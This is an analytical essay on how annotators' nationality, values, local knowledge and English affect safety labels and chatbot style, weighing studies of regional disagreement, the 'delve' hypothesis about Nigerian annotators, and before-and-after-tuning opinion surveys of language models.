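
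### A comment that divides the regions

The same team released the ratings as a dataset. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, list three comments on which the regions' majority verdicts split four against four:

| Comment, in paraphrase | Most annotators found it offensive | Most annotators did not |
|---|---|---|
| Blames feminism for transgender athletes and students | Arab countries, Latin America, North America, Oceania | India and Singapore, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
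| Asks whether growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law | Arab countries, India and Singapore, Latin America, North America | Oceania, East Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Taunts Trump supporters for defending a Christian "child predator" | India and Singapore, Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa | Arab countries, North America, East Asia, Western Europe |

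Suppose a developer trains a filter on the majority label for the comment about transgender athletes. The filter will learn that the comment is offensive if the annotators are in the United States and Canada, but not offensive if they are in Ghana and Nigeria. The second result would be the same with annotators in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, who cost far more to hire than Ghanaians. The labels for the three comments never divide North America, Oceania and Western Europe from the other regions, so a developer could not have predicted the label from knowing only that the annotators were cheap.

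These verdicts are also unreliable, because Davani and colleagues picked the comments the regions disagreed about most, and a region's majority may be only two people out of three. If every annotator had an even chance of calling a comment offensive or harmless, eight regional majorities would still split four against four 27 percent of the time. Some of the regional differences on a single comment are therefore probably due to chance. The averages over thousands of comments are much stronger evidence.

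The regions disagreed most about comments that mention Christians, Muslims, Jews, gay people or transgender people. On a measure where 0 means all regions gave the same verdict and about 0.5 means an even split, these comments averaged 0.47. Randomly chosen comments averaged 0.41, even though Davani and colleagues had drawn them mainly from those that divided earlier annotators. Comments expressing a moral sentiment averaged 0.31. Country probably matters most for religion, gender and sexuality. But people within each country may also be more divided on those subjects, which would make three-person majorities less stable.

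### Differences within a country

Davani and colleagues estimate that differences between individuals account for 39.5 percent of the variance in the offensiveness ratings, country for 2.9 percent, and region for 0.7 percent. Knowing an annotator's country therefore helps little in predicting how she will rate a comment.

Developers hire annotators in pools, and in a large pool individual differences average out while a tilt shared by annotators from the same country remains. Suppose a developer hires several pools, each drawn at random from a different country, and compares their average strictness. If each pool has one member, country and region account for about 8 percent of the variance between pools. With 11 members they account for half, and with 40, the size of the InstructGPT group, for 78 percent. Even then, the averages would typically differ by only a few tenths of a point on the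 five-point scale.

People from the same region hardly agreed with each other on these comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, annotators in sub-Saharan Africa scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.10 with people elsewhere. North Americans scored 0.14 and 0.11. Davani and colleagues also sorted participants into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Agreement within one group was 0.18, higher than in any region, but in another it was only 0.07, so similar moral views do not guarantee similar labels either.

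Two of the six moral concerns the questionnaire measured helped explain the differences between regions: Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation). Annotators who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points. Two vendors in the same city could therefore deliver different labels if one recruited more people who care strongly about avoiding harm.

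Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral concerns matter more than a country's average. This is less certain for Care, because the estimated effect of a country's average was 0.27 points, larger than the individual effect, though too imprecise to distinguish from chance (p = 0.087). With only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a country-level effect.

### How much disagreement is chance

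Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared labels from five countries. For their dataset, CREHate, 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labeled 1,580 posts as hate speech or not. Each post received five labels from each country, and the majority decided that country's verdict. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Some of this disagreement would be expected even if nationality made no difference, because each verdict was based on only five labels.

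Lee and colleagues then mixed the 25 labels for each post, drew two random groups of five, and compared their majority labels. These mixed groups agreed on about 81 percent of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average. Separating annotators by country therefore added only about two percentage points of disagreement. This slightly understates the effect of country, because the mixed groups also contained people from different countries. Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7 percent of posts, more than the mixed groups did. Singapore and South Africa agreed least, on 74 percent.

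Disagreement on 26 percent of posts may not necessarily make a filter stricter or more lenient overall. If Singaporeans and South Africans each flag the same number of posts that the other group accepts, both groups flag the same total. But models trained on the two sets of labels would learn to flag different posts, and the users those posts target would notice.

Annotators from countries with more distant norms, as measured by an index used in business research, agreed less about hate speech. The correlation was −0.66, but the five countries make only ten pairs, and four of those include Singapore. Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporeans through Tictag, the Australians, British and South Africans through Prolific, and the Americans through Mechanical Turk. The Singaporeans also agreed with each other less than any other group did. Inconsistent annotators tend to agree less with everyone,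 so this may have lowered their agreement with the other countries' annotators.

The annotation platform can affect labels independently of the annotators' country. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found significant differences in judgments of chatbot safety between regions and between platforms. A developer that compared workers at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi with workers on a crowdwork platform in Ohio could easily mistake a difference between the two workforces for a difference between Kenyans and Americans.

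### Judging chatbots

Conversations with a chatbot are closer to the material used to train one. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 93 people in India and 80 in the United States judge 990 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the usual three to five. With that many, researchers can distinguish a large national difference on a single conversation from chance, which they can't do with three ratings per region.

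The paper's detailed analysis, however, covers a second set, 350 conversations that only Americans rated. A yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations counted as an "unsafe" verdict. The annotators' majority verdict differed from that of the company's safety experts on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent of all the conversations, the experts saw a danger and the majority did not.

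These experts also write the guidelines for annotators. The Americans disagreed with their client's specialists more than Singaporeans disagreed with South Africans in CREHate. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but hiring annotators in a developer's home country clearly does not by itself make their judgments match the developer's standards.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a broad range of safety datasets and also concludes that annotators' cultural values affect their labels. It finds that datasets often lack the information needed to check this. It argues that developers should recruit by cultural background as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, using the country where someone has lived longest if no better measure is available. If money is short, they can have a language model pick out the culturally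 sensitive items and reserve human labeling for those.

None of these studies asked people to choose between two acceptable answers, but *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) comes closest. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers. They came from 75 countries, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data. Each participant wrote an opening question, saw answers from up to four chatbots, and rated them on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two more answers at each turn.

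PRISM records real preferences and links each one to a profile of the person, but its participants rated answers to their own questions. If Indians gave higher scores to cautious answers than Americans did, they might value caution more, or they might have asked about riskier subjects. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing a saved question and its answers to new participants in several countries. PRISM also has few participants from most countries. Its two representative samples, from Britain and the United States, had 300 people each, which leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, or an average of about 12 per country.

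### Different values or missing knowledge

Annotators with the same values may still label an item differently because one lacks local knowledge. One post in CREHate contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most Australian, British and South African annotators labeled it as hate, but most Americans and Singaporeans did not, quite possibly because they had never seen the word. South Africans were the only group not to label as hate a racist joke that depends on knowing who lives in Harlem. A one-line explanation might have changed the labels in both cases.

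A third post accused Malays of being "holier than thou". Australians and Britons labeled it as hate, while Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans must have known whom the post was about, since Malays are one of Singapore's main ethnic groups. They may tolerate such complaints more, or they may have recognized a familiar grumble that foreigners read as an attack on a minority. Cultural distance explains the disagreement better here, and a note about who Malays are would probably not remove it.

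Lee and colleagues attributed 44.3 percent of the disagreement in 400 posts to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5 percent to subjective reactions, such as personal views on a divisive topic or tolerance for swearing. Two of the researchers assigned these causes by reading the posts, without asking the annotators, so the percentages are informed guesses. Local knowledge also seems to contribute. Labels matched across countries for 80.5 percent of the posts from an existing, mostly American collection, but only 76.2 percent of those gathered from the other four countries.

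*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests local knowledge in chatbots that can read images. Its 6,448 prompts come from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In one, a user shows the chatbot a picture of a clock and asks whether to give it as a present. In Chinese, the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as the phrase for attending a funeral. Another prompt is about packing an e-cigarette, which is unremarkable in most countries but illegal in Singapore.

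An American annotator who approves of the clock may have the same values as a Taiwanese annotator, and would probably change her answer if someone told her about the clock's association with funerals. For these prompts, hiring people in the user's own country makes the labels more accurate, regardless of the effect on price. Parrish and colleagues had three local people judge each sampled reply, asking separately whether it was safe and whether it was culturally appropriate.

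Pluralis cannot show how Pakistanis and Koreans would judge the same reply, because under 1 percent of the combinations of text and image appear in more than one country's set. It does show how much annotators from the same country agree with each other. Agreement was above 0.91 out of 1 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. Among Koreans, it was above 0.9 on English prompts but only about 0.5 on Korean ones. Different people labeled the English and Korean prompts, so the language may not be the reason.

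Grouping labels by country can also hide which communities the annotators come from. In India, vendors supplied four annotators for each language, and all the Hindi and Tamil annotators were Hindu. In Singapore, the vendor's pool consisted of Malay and Tamil speakers, with no group from the Chinese majority. These annotators might well judge an insult to Malays differently from Chinese Singaporeans, yet a developer would record both groups' labels as "Singapore".

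Poor English could also produce differences between countries. Participants in D3CODE could answer "I do not understand this message". Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so for about 6 percent of comments, compared with about 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia. If poor English explained much of the regional differences in labels, one would expect the opposite pattern. But annotators whose first language isn't English may have guessed instead of admitting confusion, particularly if they worried that admitting it would count against them. Davani and colleagues relied on participants' own descriptions of their English, so they could not check whether this happened.

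### From survey panels to hired annotators

These studies mostly asked people for their own opinion, whereas vendors pay people to apply a client's rules. Davani and colleagues partly tested the effect of rules by giving half their participants a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regions differed less in that half, where a statistic comparing regional differences with chance variation was about a fifth lower (15.22, against 18.95 without the definition). Commercial guidelines are far more detailed, so national differences in hired annotators' labels are probably smaller wherever the guideline gives a clear answer, as GlobalLogic's did on repeated slurs. There is less reason to expect smaller differences where the guideline leaves the choice to the annotator, as in the marriage example.

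The studies also don't show how low pay affects labeling. Davani and colleagues followed each country's minimum wage rules and paid more than the going rate for a task that typically took 13 minutes. Lee and colleagues paid more than £9 an hour, including in South Africa. Neither team varied the pay, so they could not tell whether a badly paid annotator in Lagos labels differently from a well-paid one. Their participants also didn't depend on a single client for months at a time.

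Hired annotators may not be typical of their country either. Most of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey had a degree. Lee and colleagues found that labels varied with education, gender and race, so a pool of graduates could label differently from the general population. Graduates might be closer to an American client's views because they have read more of the same books and websites, but none of these studies compares them with less educated people from the same country.

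The survey panels are skewed in a similar way. Everyone in Davani and colleagues' study was online and said they had good English, and 74 percent of the Ghanaians were between 18 and 30, while under 4 percent were over 50. This makes the study a poor guide to what Ghanaians as a whole find offensive. But the skew may help in predicting the labels a vendor in Accra would deliver, since the vendor would probably recruit many of the same kind of people.

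The effect of training is harder to account for. Davani and colleagues chose a survey panel partly because professional annotators have specialized training or experience that may change how they work, and partly because most annotation platforms offer little cultural variety. Their participants had neither this training nor any screening for agreement with a client, either of which might have made Ghanaians and Canadians label more alike.

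Davani and colleagues found one possible effect of the labor market on a finished product. They compared their participants' ratings with those of Perspective API, Jigsaw's commercial filter for toxic comments. The filter's scores matched the majority verdicts of annotators in Latin America and the Arab countries best, and those of annotators in Oceania and East Asia least. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be because developers recruit many crowdworkers in poorer countries. But they don't identify who labeled the filter's training data, and they offer another explanation. The filter gives high toxicity scores in general, and annotators in Oceania and East Asia were the least likely to find comments offensive.

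## The word "delve" and annotators' English in chatbots

The best-known claim that annotators left an imprint on a model concerns the word "delve". In early 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT used it far more often than most people do. Hern (2024) offered an explanation in a Guardian column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in business English in Nigeria than in England or the United States. In his account, African annotators, hired because they were cheap, used the word in the training examples they wrote, which produced a chatbot that "writes slightly like an African".

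The explanation that chatbots picked up "delve" from Nigerian annotators is right only if chatbots overuse the word, Nigerians use it more than Britons and Americans do, and Nigerians helped to train ChatGPT. The evidence is strong for the first claim but thin for the other two.

### How common the word is

For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real medical papers. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts, compared with 0.3 times in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. The word became about 70 times more common in newly published abstracts between 2020 and 2024. Twenty other words followed the same pattern, including "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing".

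The overused words change from one model to the next. When Juzek and Ward gave the same summaries to GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, "delves" fell to 23 per million, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that annotators may have started to mark "delves" down, though the test could also have caused the change. Hern's explanation covers only "delve". He mentions that ChatGPT also overuses "tapestry" and "testament", but doesn't claim that either is typical of Nigerian business English.

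Hern gives no source for the frequency of "delve" in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found no sign that they were especially common in any one variety of English. But most of these collections have only about a million words, too few to measure a rare word well. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, counted "delve" in the written part of the Nigerian collection and found it about four times as often as in a sample of American writing. This supports Hern, but the Nigerian figure is based on five uses in 400,000 words, and one or two writers could account for all of them.

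Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not in Nigerian or Ghanaian English. Ugwuanyi concludes that corpus evidence doesn't support Hern's claim.

That goes too far, because Hern compared Nigeria only with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still be well above both. Ugwuanyi gives no rates for individual countries, so readers can't check. A word could also be common in Nigerian business writing but not in Nigerian newspapers. The collection includes articles published after ChatGPT's release, and the rate of "delve into" across all countries was about 1.5 per million words from 2018 to 2022 and 4.7 in 2023. A country could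 therefore rank high partly because its journalists use chatbots.

The news figures weaken the inference that a chatbot's frequent use of "delve" comes from Nigerian annotators. If Malaysians and Indians use "delve into" more than Nigerians do, its frequent use by a chatbot would point at least as much to annotators in Malaysia or India as to annotators in Nigeria.

### Whether Nigerians trained ChatGPT

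The only annotator Hern names is Mophat Okinyi, a Kenyan who moderated content for OpenAI in Nairobi. Moderating content doesn't involve writing answers for a chatbot to imitate. The InstructGPT contractors wrote and compared answers, but the largest groups in OpenAI's incomplete survey of them were Filipinos, Bangladeshis and Americans.

The claim became more specific as people repeated it. In a blog post named after the column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison gives Nigeria as an example of where companies such as OpenAI often send annotation work. In a LinkedIn post that Ugwuanyi reproduces, a University of Utah professor wrote that a large pool of Nigerian annotators refined ChatGPT. Neither Willison nor the professor cites a document that shows this.

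The closest thing to documentation that Nigerians trained ChatGPT is indirect. The newsletter item *African AI data workers are being locked out* (Alex, 2024) relays reports that Remotasks had blocked workers in Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, and describes the platform as one that OpenAI used. Nigerians therefore probably worked on a platform that had OpenAI as a client. But Remotasks also sold labels for self-driving cars, and no public record shows which of its workers wrote or judged ChatGPT's answers. Nigerian annotators may well have trained the model that overused "delve", but nobody has shown that they did.

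### Whether annotators prefer such words

Even if the Nigerian part of the story is wrong, annotators could be the source of the favored words. Juzek and Ward's first experiment on this was inconclusive. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the favored words, and found no significant preference overall. But participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious.

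Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again with a better design. They first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, and had them write the rest. The tuned model used "underscore" about 30 times as often as the base model, and "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used all but one of those words more often than the people who wrote the real second halves.

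This is strong evidence that the habit comes mostly from tuning rather than from the pretraining text. But tuning has several stages, including training on example answers and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that human preferences are the most plausible cause because none of the other stages is known to produce such habits.

To test this, they had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts. They scored each version by how many of the favored words it contained, giving more weight to words that tuning had increased most. They then made 30 pairs, each matching a version rich in these words with one of about the same length that had few. Through Prolific, they recruited 400 people in Global South countries where English is widely used, 90 percent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each participant saw 20 of the pairs and chose the version they preferred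 in each.

Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 percent of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version rich in favored words over the other version 52.4 percent of the time.

The result is less certain than it looks. The main significance test treats every rating as independent, although only 213 people supplied them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between texts, but the test they report from it compares the preference with zero instead of 50 percent, the value that would mean no preference. Their figures imply a plausible range of about 49 to 55 percent, which includes no preference.

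If the preference is real, training could enlarge it. By the formula used in the marriage example, 52.4 percent corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1. At a penalty of 0.1, a model that first wrote each version half the time would end up writing the word-rich one about 72 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward also cite research in which slight preferences for features such as bold type and emoji greatly changed a model's behavior.

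This can't easily explain the most extreme words. The same gap and penalty would make a rare kind of text at most 2.6 times as common, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. An increase that large would require a penalty of about 0.02, or annotators who liked the word much more than these participants did. But participants seem to have disliked it, choosing the word-rich version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. Perhaps the word had become as suspicious as "delve" by the time they saw it, but not when the annotators who worked on Llama judged it.

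### What the experiment leaves open

Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from rich countries. Americans shown the same 30 pairs might also have chosen the word-rich version 52.4 percent of the time. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that human feedback has an effect, but none that geography does.

Juzek and Ward's study also doesn't test "delve", because they removed every version that contained it or any of 20 other notorious words. Hern's explanation was mainly about examples that annotators wrote, while the study's participants only chose between texts. Someone who never writes "intricate" might still prefer an abstract that contains it.

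Participants earned an average of $15 an hour, far more than most annotators in Nairobi earn. Juzek and Ward had suggested in the earlier paper that rushed annotators might treat impressive words as a sign of quality because spotting them takes less time than judging the content. This shortcut, like choosing the longer answer, could explain the favored words without reference to dialect. An experiment with decent pay and no tight deadline might underestimate how often annotators take it. The attention checks might add to the underestimate if the people who failed them were the ones who skimmed.

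Age is another possible explanation. The participants' average age was 30, and annotators also tend to be young. Almost all the favored words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, so Juzek and Ward suggest that young annotators may have sped up that change. In that case, young American annotators might have had much the same effect.

### Two Llama models and a platform's departure

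Chooi tried to isolate the effect of Nigerian annotators by using Remotasks' departure from Nigeria in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 before that date and Llama 3.1 four months after it. If Nigerians helped to tune only the first, tuning should have moved Llama 2 closer to Nigerian English than it moved Llama 3.1. Chooi compared how often pairs of adjacent words occurred in the models' answers and in collections of Nigerian and American writing, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap:

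| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 |

Chooi found that tuning moved both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both American and Nigerian English. Llama 2 moved twice as far from the American texts as from the Nigerian ones, so Chooi's description of it as moving toward Nigerian English is true only relative to American English. Llama 3.1 moved slightly farther from the Nigerian texts. These shifts are small, and Chooi gives no margins of error.

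Both base models were already closer to the Nigerian texts before any annotator had influenced them, probably because the two collections contain different kinds of writing. Phrases such as "I was" and "and then" are typical of the American texts, which suggests that they contain more storytelling. Chooi acknowledges that a difference in subject matter could explain the results.

The tuned Llama 2 also avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian writing tends to, while the tuned Llama 3.1 used more of them. Nigerian annotators could have caused this difference, but so could new labeling instructions that asked for a more conversational tone. No document shows that Nigerians worked on either project. Chooi infers their involvement from Meta's probable use of Scale AI, which owns Remotasks. For Llama 3.1, Meta could also have used labels that Nigerians produced before the shutdown.

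The tuned Llama 3.1, supposedly free of Nigerian influence, used "delve" more often than the tuned Llama 2, the opposite of what we would expect if Nigerian influence explained the word. It appeared 12 times in about 244,000 word pairs from Llama 3.1 and 7 times in about 224,000 from Llama 2. Chooi says these counts are too small to settle the question.

### Kenyan school English

The Kenyan writer Olang has a different explanation for why chatbots sound like educated Africans. In an essay about being mistaken for ChatGPT, he describes the English composition paper in Kenya's primary school leaving exam. Pupils had forty minutes, and their place at a good secondary school could depend on the mark. Teachers drilled them for years to open with a proverb, link their paragraphs and use "wow words", such as "strode purposefully" instead of "walked". Olang traces this style to the English of colonial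 administrators and missionaries, which independent Kenya kept as a sign of education.

Language models learn from books, academic papers and legal documents, which are full of similar English. According to Olang, Kenyans and chatbots write alike because they learned from the same kind of text, so annotators need not have passed the style on to the models.

Olang describes his own schooling and doesn't count words. His explanation also can't be complete, because pretraining would have given the base model the same formal English. Juzek and Ward's base model was continuing scientific abstracts, which are highly formal, yet it used the favored words much less than the tuned model did. The two accounts are consistent if tuning strengthened a formal style that the base model already had. Annotators anywhere might reward that style when asked to pick the better answer, and so might a client. Ugwuanyi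 argues that annotators are usually instructed to prioritize correctness and consistency, and that these instructions promote standard English over the annotators' own.

Whatever the cause of the resemblance, people whose English resembles ChatGPT's can be suspected of using it. A client returned a proposal Olang had spent days on, asking for "a more human touch" because it sounded like ChatGPT. In April 2024 the American investor Paul Graham wrote that he had noticed "delve" in an email pitching a project, and called the word a sign that ChatGPT had written the text. His post drew more than 17 million views. Many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school, and TheCable, a Nigerian news site, reported their concern that international students would face the same suspicion.

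Hern had foreseen some of this, calling it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like a machine. Ugwuanyi objects that the phrase implies that sounding African is undesirable. AI-writing detectors may add to the problem. Chooi cites research showing that they are biased against non-native speakers, and suggests that they may also flag people who write like the annotators, though nobody has tested this.

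### What would settle the question

Chooi describes an experiment that would separate the effect of annotators' English from other causes. Researchers would train one base model on a set of example answers, then tune separate copies on preferences from annotators in different English-speaking countries. All the annotators would judge the same pairs under the same instructions. If the copy tuned on Nigerians' preferences used the favored words more than the copy tuned on Americans' preferences, nationality would be the likely reason.

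To test Hern's version, both groups would also have to write example answers. Rushing half the annotators in each country would show whether haste matters more than dialect. Researchers should probably avoid "delve" as the test word, since many annotators now recognize it as a sign of AI. They would also need more data than Juzek and Ward had. If Nigerians chose the word-rich version 52.4 percent of the time and Americans 50 percent, researchers would need about 6,800 independent labels from each country for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

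Chooi proposes a cheaper check that uses existing models. Remotasks left Kenya but stayed in the Philippines, so one could test whether later models moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. Interpreting the result would still require guessing who had worked on which model.

### Style and values

Even a proven imprint on vocabulary would be weak evidence of an imprint on values. Vocabulary is part of style, along with length and layout, whereas an imprint on values is a lasting difference in what the model recommends, endorses or refuses. In the marriage example, a chatbot could suggest the trusted aunt in formal English or in slang. It could also give answer A by telling the user to "delve into" her own wishes, even if "delve" came from Nigerian English.

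Annotators also have more opportunity to affect a model's style than its opinions. In the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues studied, the two answers in a pair usually took the same position, so annotators could choose between them by wording but not by opinion. Annotators may therefore have had little influence on the model's position on marriage or religion through the datasets that produced its favored words.

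Politeness is harder to classify, because it is partly a matter of wording but can also reflect a belief about how much respect people owe each other. The Utah professor wondered whether ChatGPT's emails were very polite because of Nigerian annotators, for whom elaborate greetings and praise might be normal. He offered no evidence, and a client's instructions to be courteous would have the same effect.

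One small student project, *Subliminal preference transfer in LLMs*, tried to measure whether a model picks up both the writing style and the opinions of the people who supply its preference data. It tuned copies of a very small model, each on about 600 preference pairs from people in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico), using only conversations on neutral topics. The American and British copies differed slightly in punctuation and vocabulary, but no copy reliably matched its own country's opinions better than the other copies did. The model and datasets were too small to show much about commercial chatbots. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the write-up as AI-written.

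## Do finished models hold the opinions of their annotators' countries?

Researchers who put opinion polls to AI models have mostly found that the answers resemble opinion in the United States and Western Europe. If annotators pass their values on to a chatbot, tuning should move its opinions towards those of the countries where they live. OpenAI's early models are an obvious place to look for this shift, because Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the two largest groups among the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey.

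That alone doesn't refute the prediction. A model could start out with very American opinions, shift somewhat towards Filipino ones during tuning, and still end up closer to the American ones. Researchers have to compare the tuned model with its base model to detect any shift.

### Polling a model

A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question from a survey and records the probability the model assigns to each answer. If the developer hides the probabilities, the researcher can ask the question many times or have the model state percentages. She then compares the result with the share of people in a country or group who chose each answer.

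Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured how far a model's answers would have to shift along the response scale to match the public's. Suppose a survey asks whether parents should have a say in whom their children marry. The public splits 20, 35, 25 and 20 percent across four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A model that always gives the most popular answer, "agree", is on average 0.85 steps away from the public. The largest possible distance is 3 steps, so its similarity score is 1 − 0.85/3, or about 0.72. A model that picks answers at random scores 0.95.

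So a model can become less similar to everyone just by becoming more decisive. Tuning often has this effect, which makes it harder to tell from these scores whether a model's opinions have moved towards those of a particular country.

### Current models

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They first asked each question in English without naming a country. They then varied the wording for 13 combinations of language and country, and measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answers and those of people in that country.

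The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict how someone from a given country would answer reduced the average distance from 0.34 to 0.27, but telling it only that the user came from that country hardly changed the distance. Asking in the local language, without naming a country, moved three of the four models slightly farther from the people who spoke it. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less Kenyan by rephrasing the question. The answers a model gives when nobody mentions a country matter most for judging whether its annotators left an imprint.

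Those default answers were not close to public opinion in some of the countries known for cheap annotation. Asking for a prediction helped most in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and Kenya, where people's answers differ visibly from the models' defaults on prominent social values. This is evidence against the idea that Kenyan or Indian annotators passed their opinions on to the models, but it is weak because the developers haven't disclosed who labeled their data, and tuning could have moved the models closer to Kenyan opinion from a starting point even further away.

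Newer models also contain a good deal of information about national opinion. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten survey questions. They placed the estimates on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which arranges countries along two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and covers religion, obedience and family norms. The other runs from concern with economic and physical security to "self-expression", which includes tolerance, gender equality and political participation.

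The models generally put countries near their most recent surveyed positions, though the estimates tended to be several years out of date. The models also captured only part of the change in countries' values over two decades and rarely reproduced reversals. But a model can describe a country's opinions without giving them as its own, so good results on this kind of test are no evidence that annotators influenced the model's own opinions.

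### The Western lean in earlier models

The finding that models lean towards the West comes largely from studies of older models. In 2023 Durmus and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, and found that a version of Claude gave answers closest to Western opinion. According to Wedgwood and colleagues, Durmus's team also found that asking a model to answer for another country could produce stereotyped justifications. Atari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using psychological measures, also in 2023. According to Daryani and colleagues, they found that models' responses were closest to those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.

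Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national survey data. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), all five fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of cultural values, in the secular and self-expressive part. Much of the Global South is in the opposite part. Accounts of the study differ on whether naming a country in the prompt helped. *Cultural Misalignment* reports that the models stayed near the Western countries even when a country was named, while Daryani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that naming a country can shift the answers towards it.

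These studies tested finished models, so they can't show whether tuning made the models' opinions more or less Western.

### Before and after tuning

Santurkar and colleagues included both base and tuned models. They took 1,498 questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. The scores below are for an OpenAI base model, davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback:

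| American group | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

In Santurkar and colleagues' table, the tuned model is less similar to every group than the base model is, with the smallest declines for liberals and high earners. They describe this as a shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. Much of the general decline probably occurred because the tuned model typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which no large group of Americans does. This resembles the preference collapse that the mathematics of RLHF predicts.

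The comparison also can't isolate the effect of tuning, because the public descriptions of the models were incomplete and the two may differ in other ways. A tuned model from AI21 Labs behaved much like the base models, so human feedback doesn't always produce the shift.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to other countries. They selected the 245 questions in GlobalOpinionQA that had answers from all of seven countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They then tested four tuned models and the base models underneath them. For Meta's Llama 2, the table gives the model's similarity to American opinion minus its similarity to opinion in another country, in percentage points:

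| Compared with | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The base model's answers were closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, and tuning reversed this in all the models. The balance between the United States and either Germany or Australia did not change significantly, so the models seem to have moved towards rich Western countries in general relative to the other three. The shift was modest, at a few points, and part of it could again come from decisiveness. A base model that spreads its answers widely will be about equally similar to many countries, and any lean it has may show only once its answers become more concentrated.

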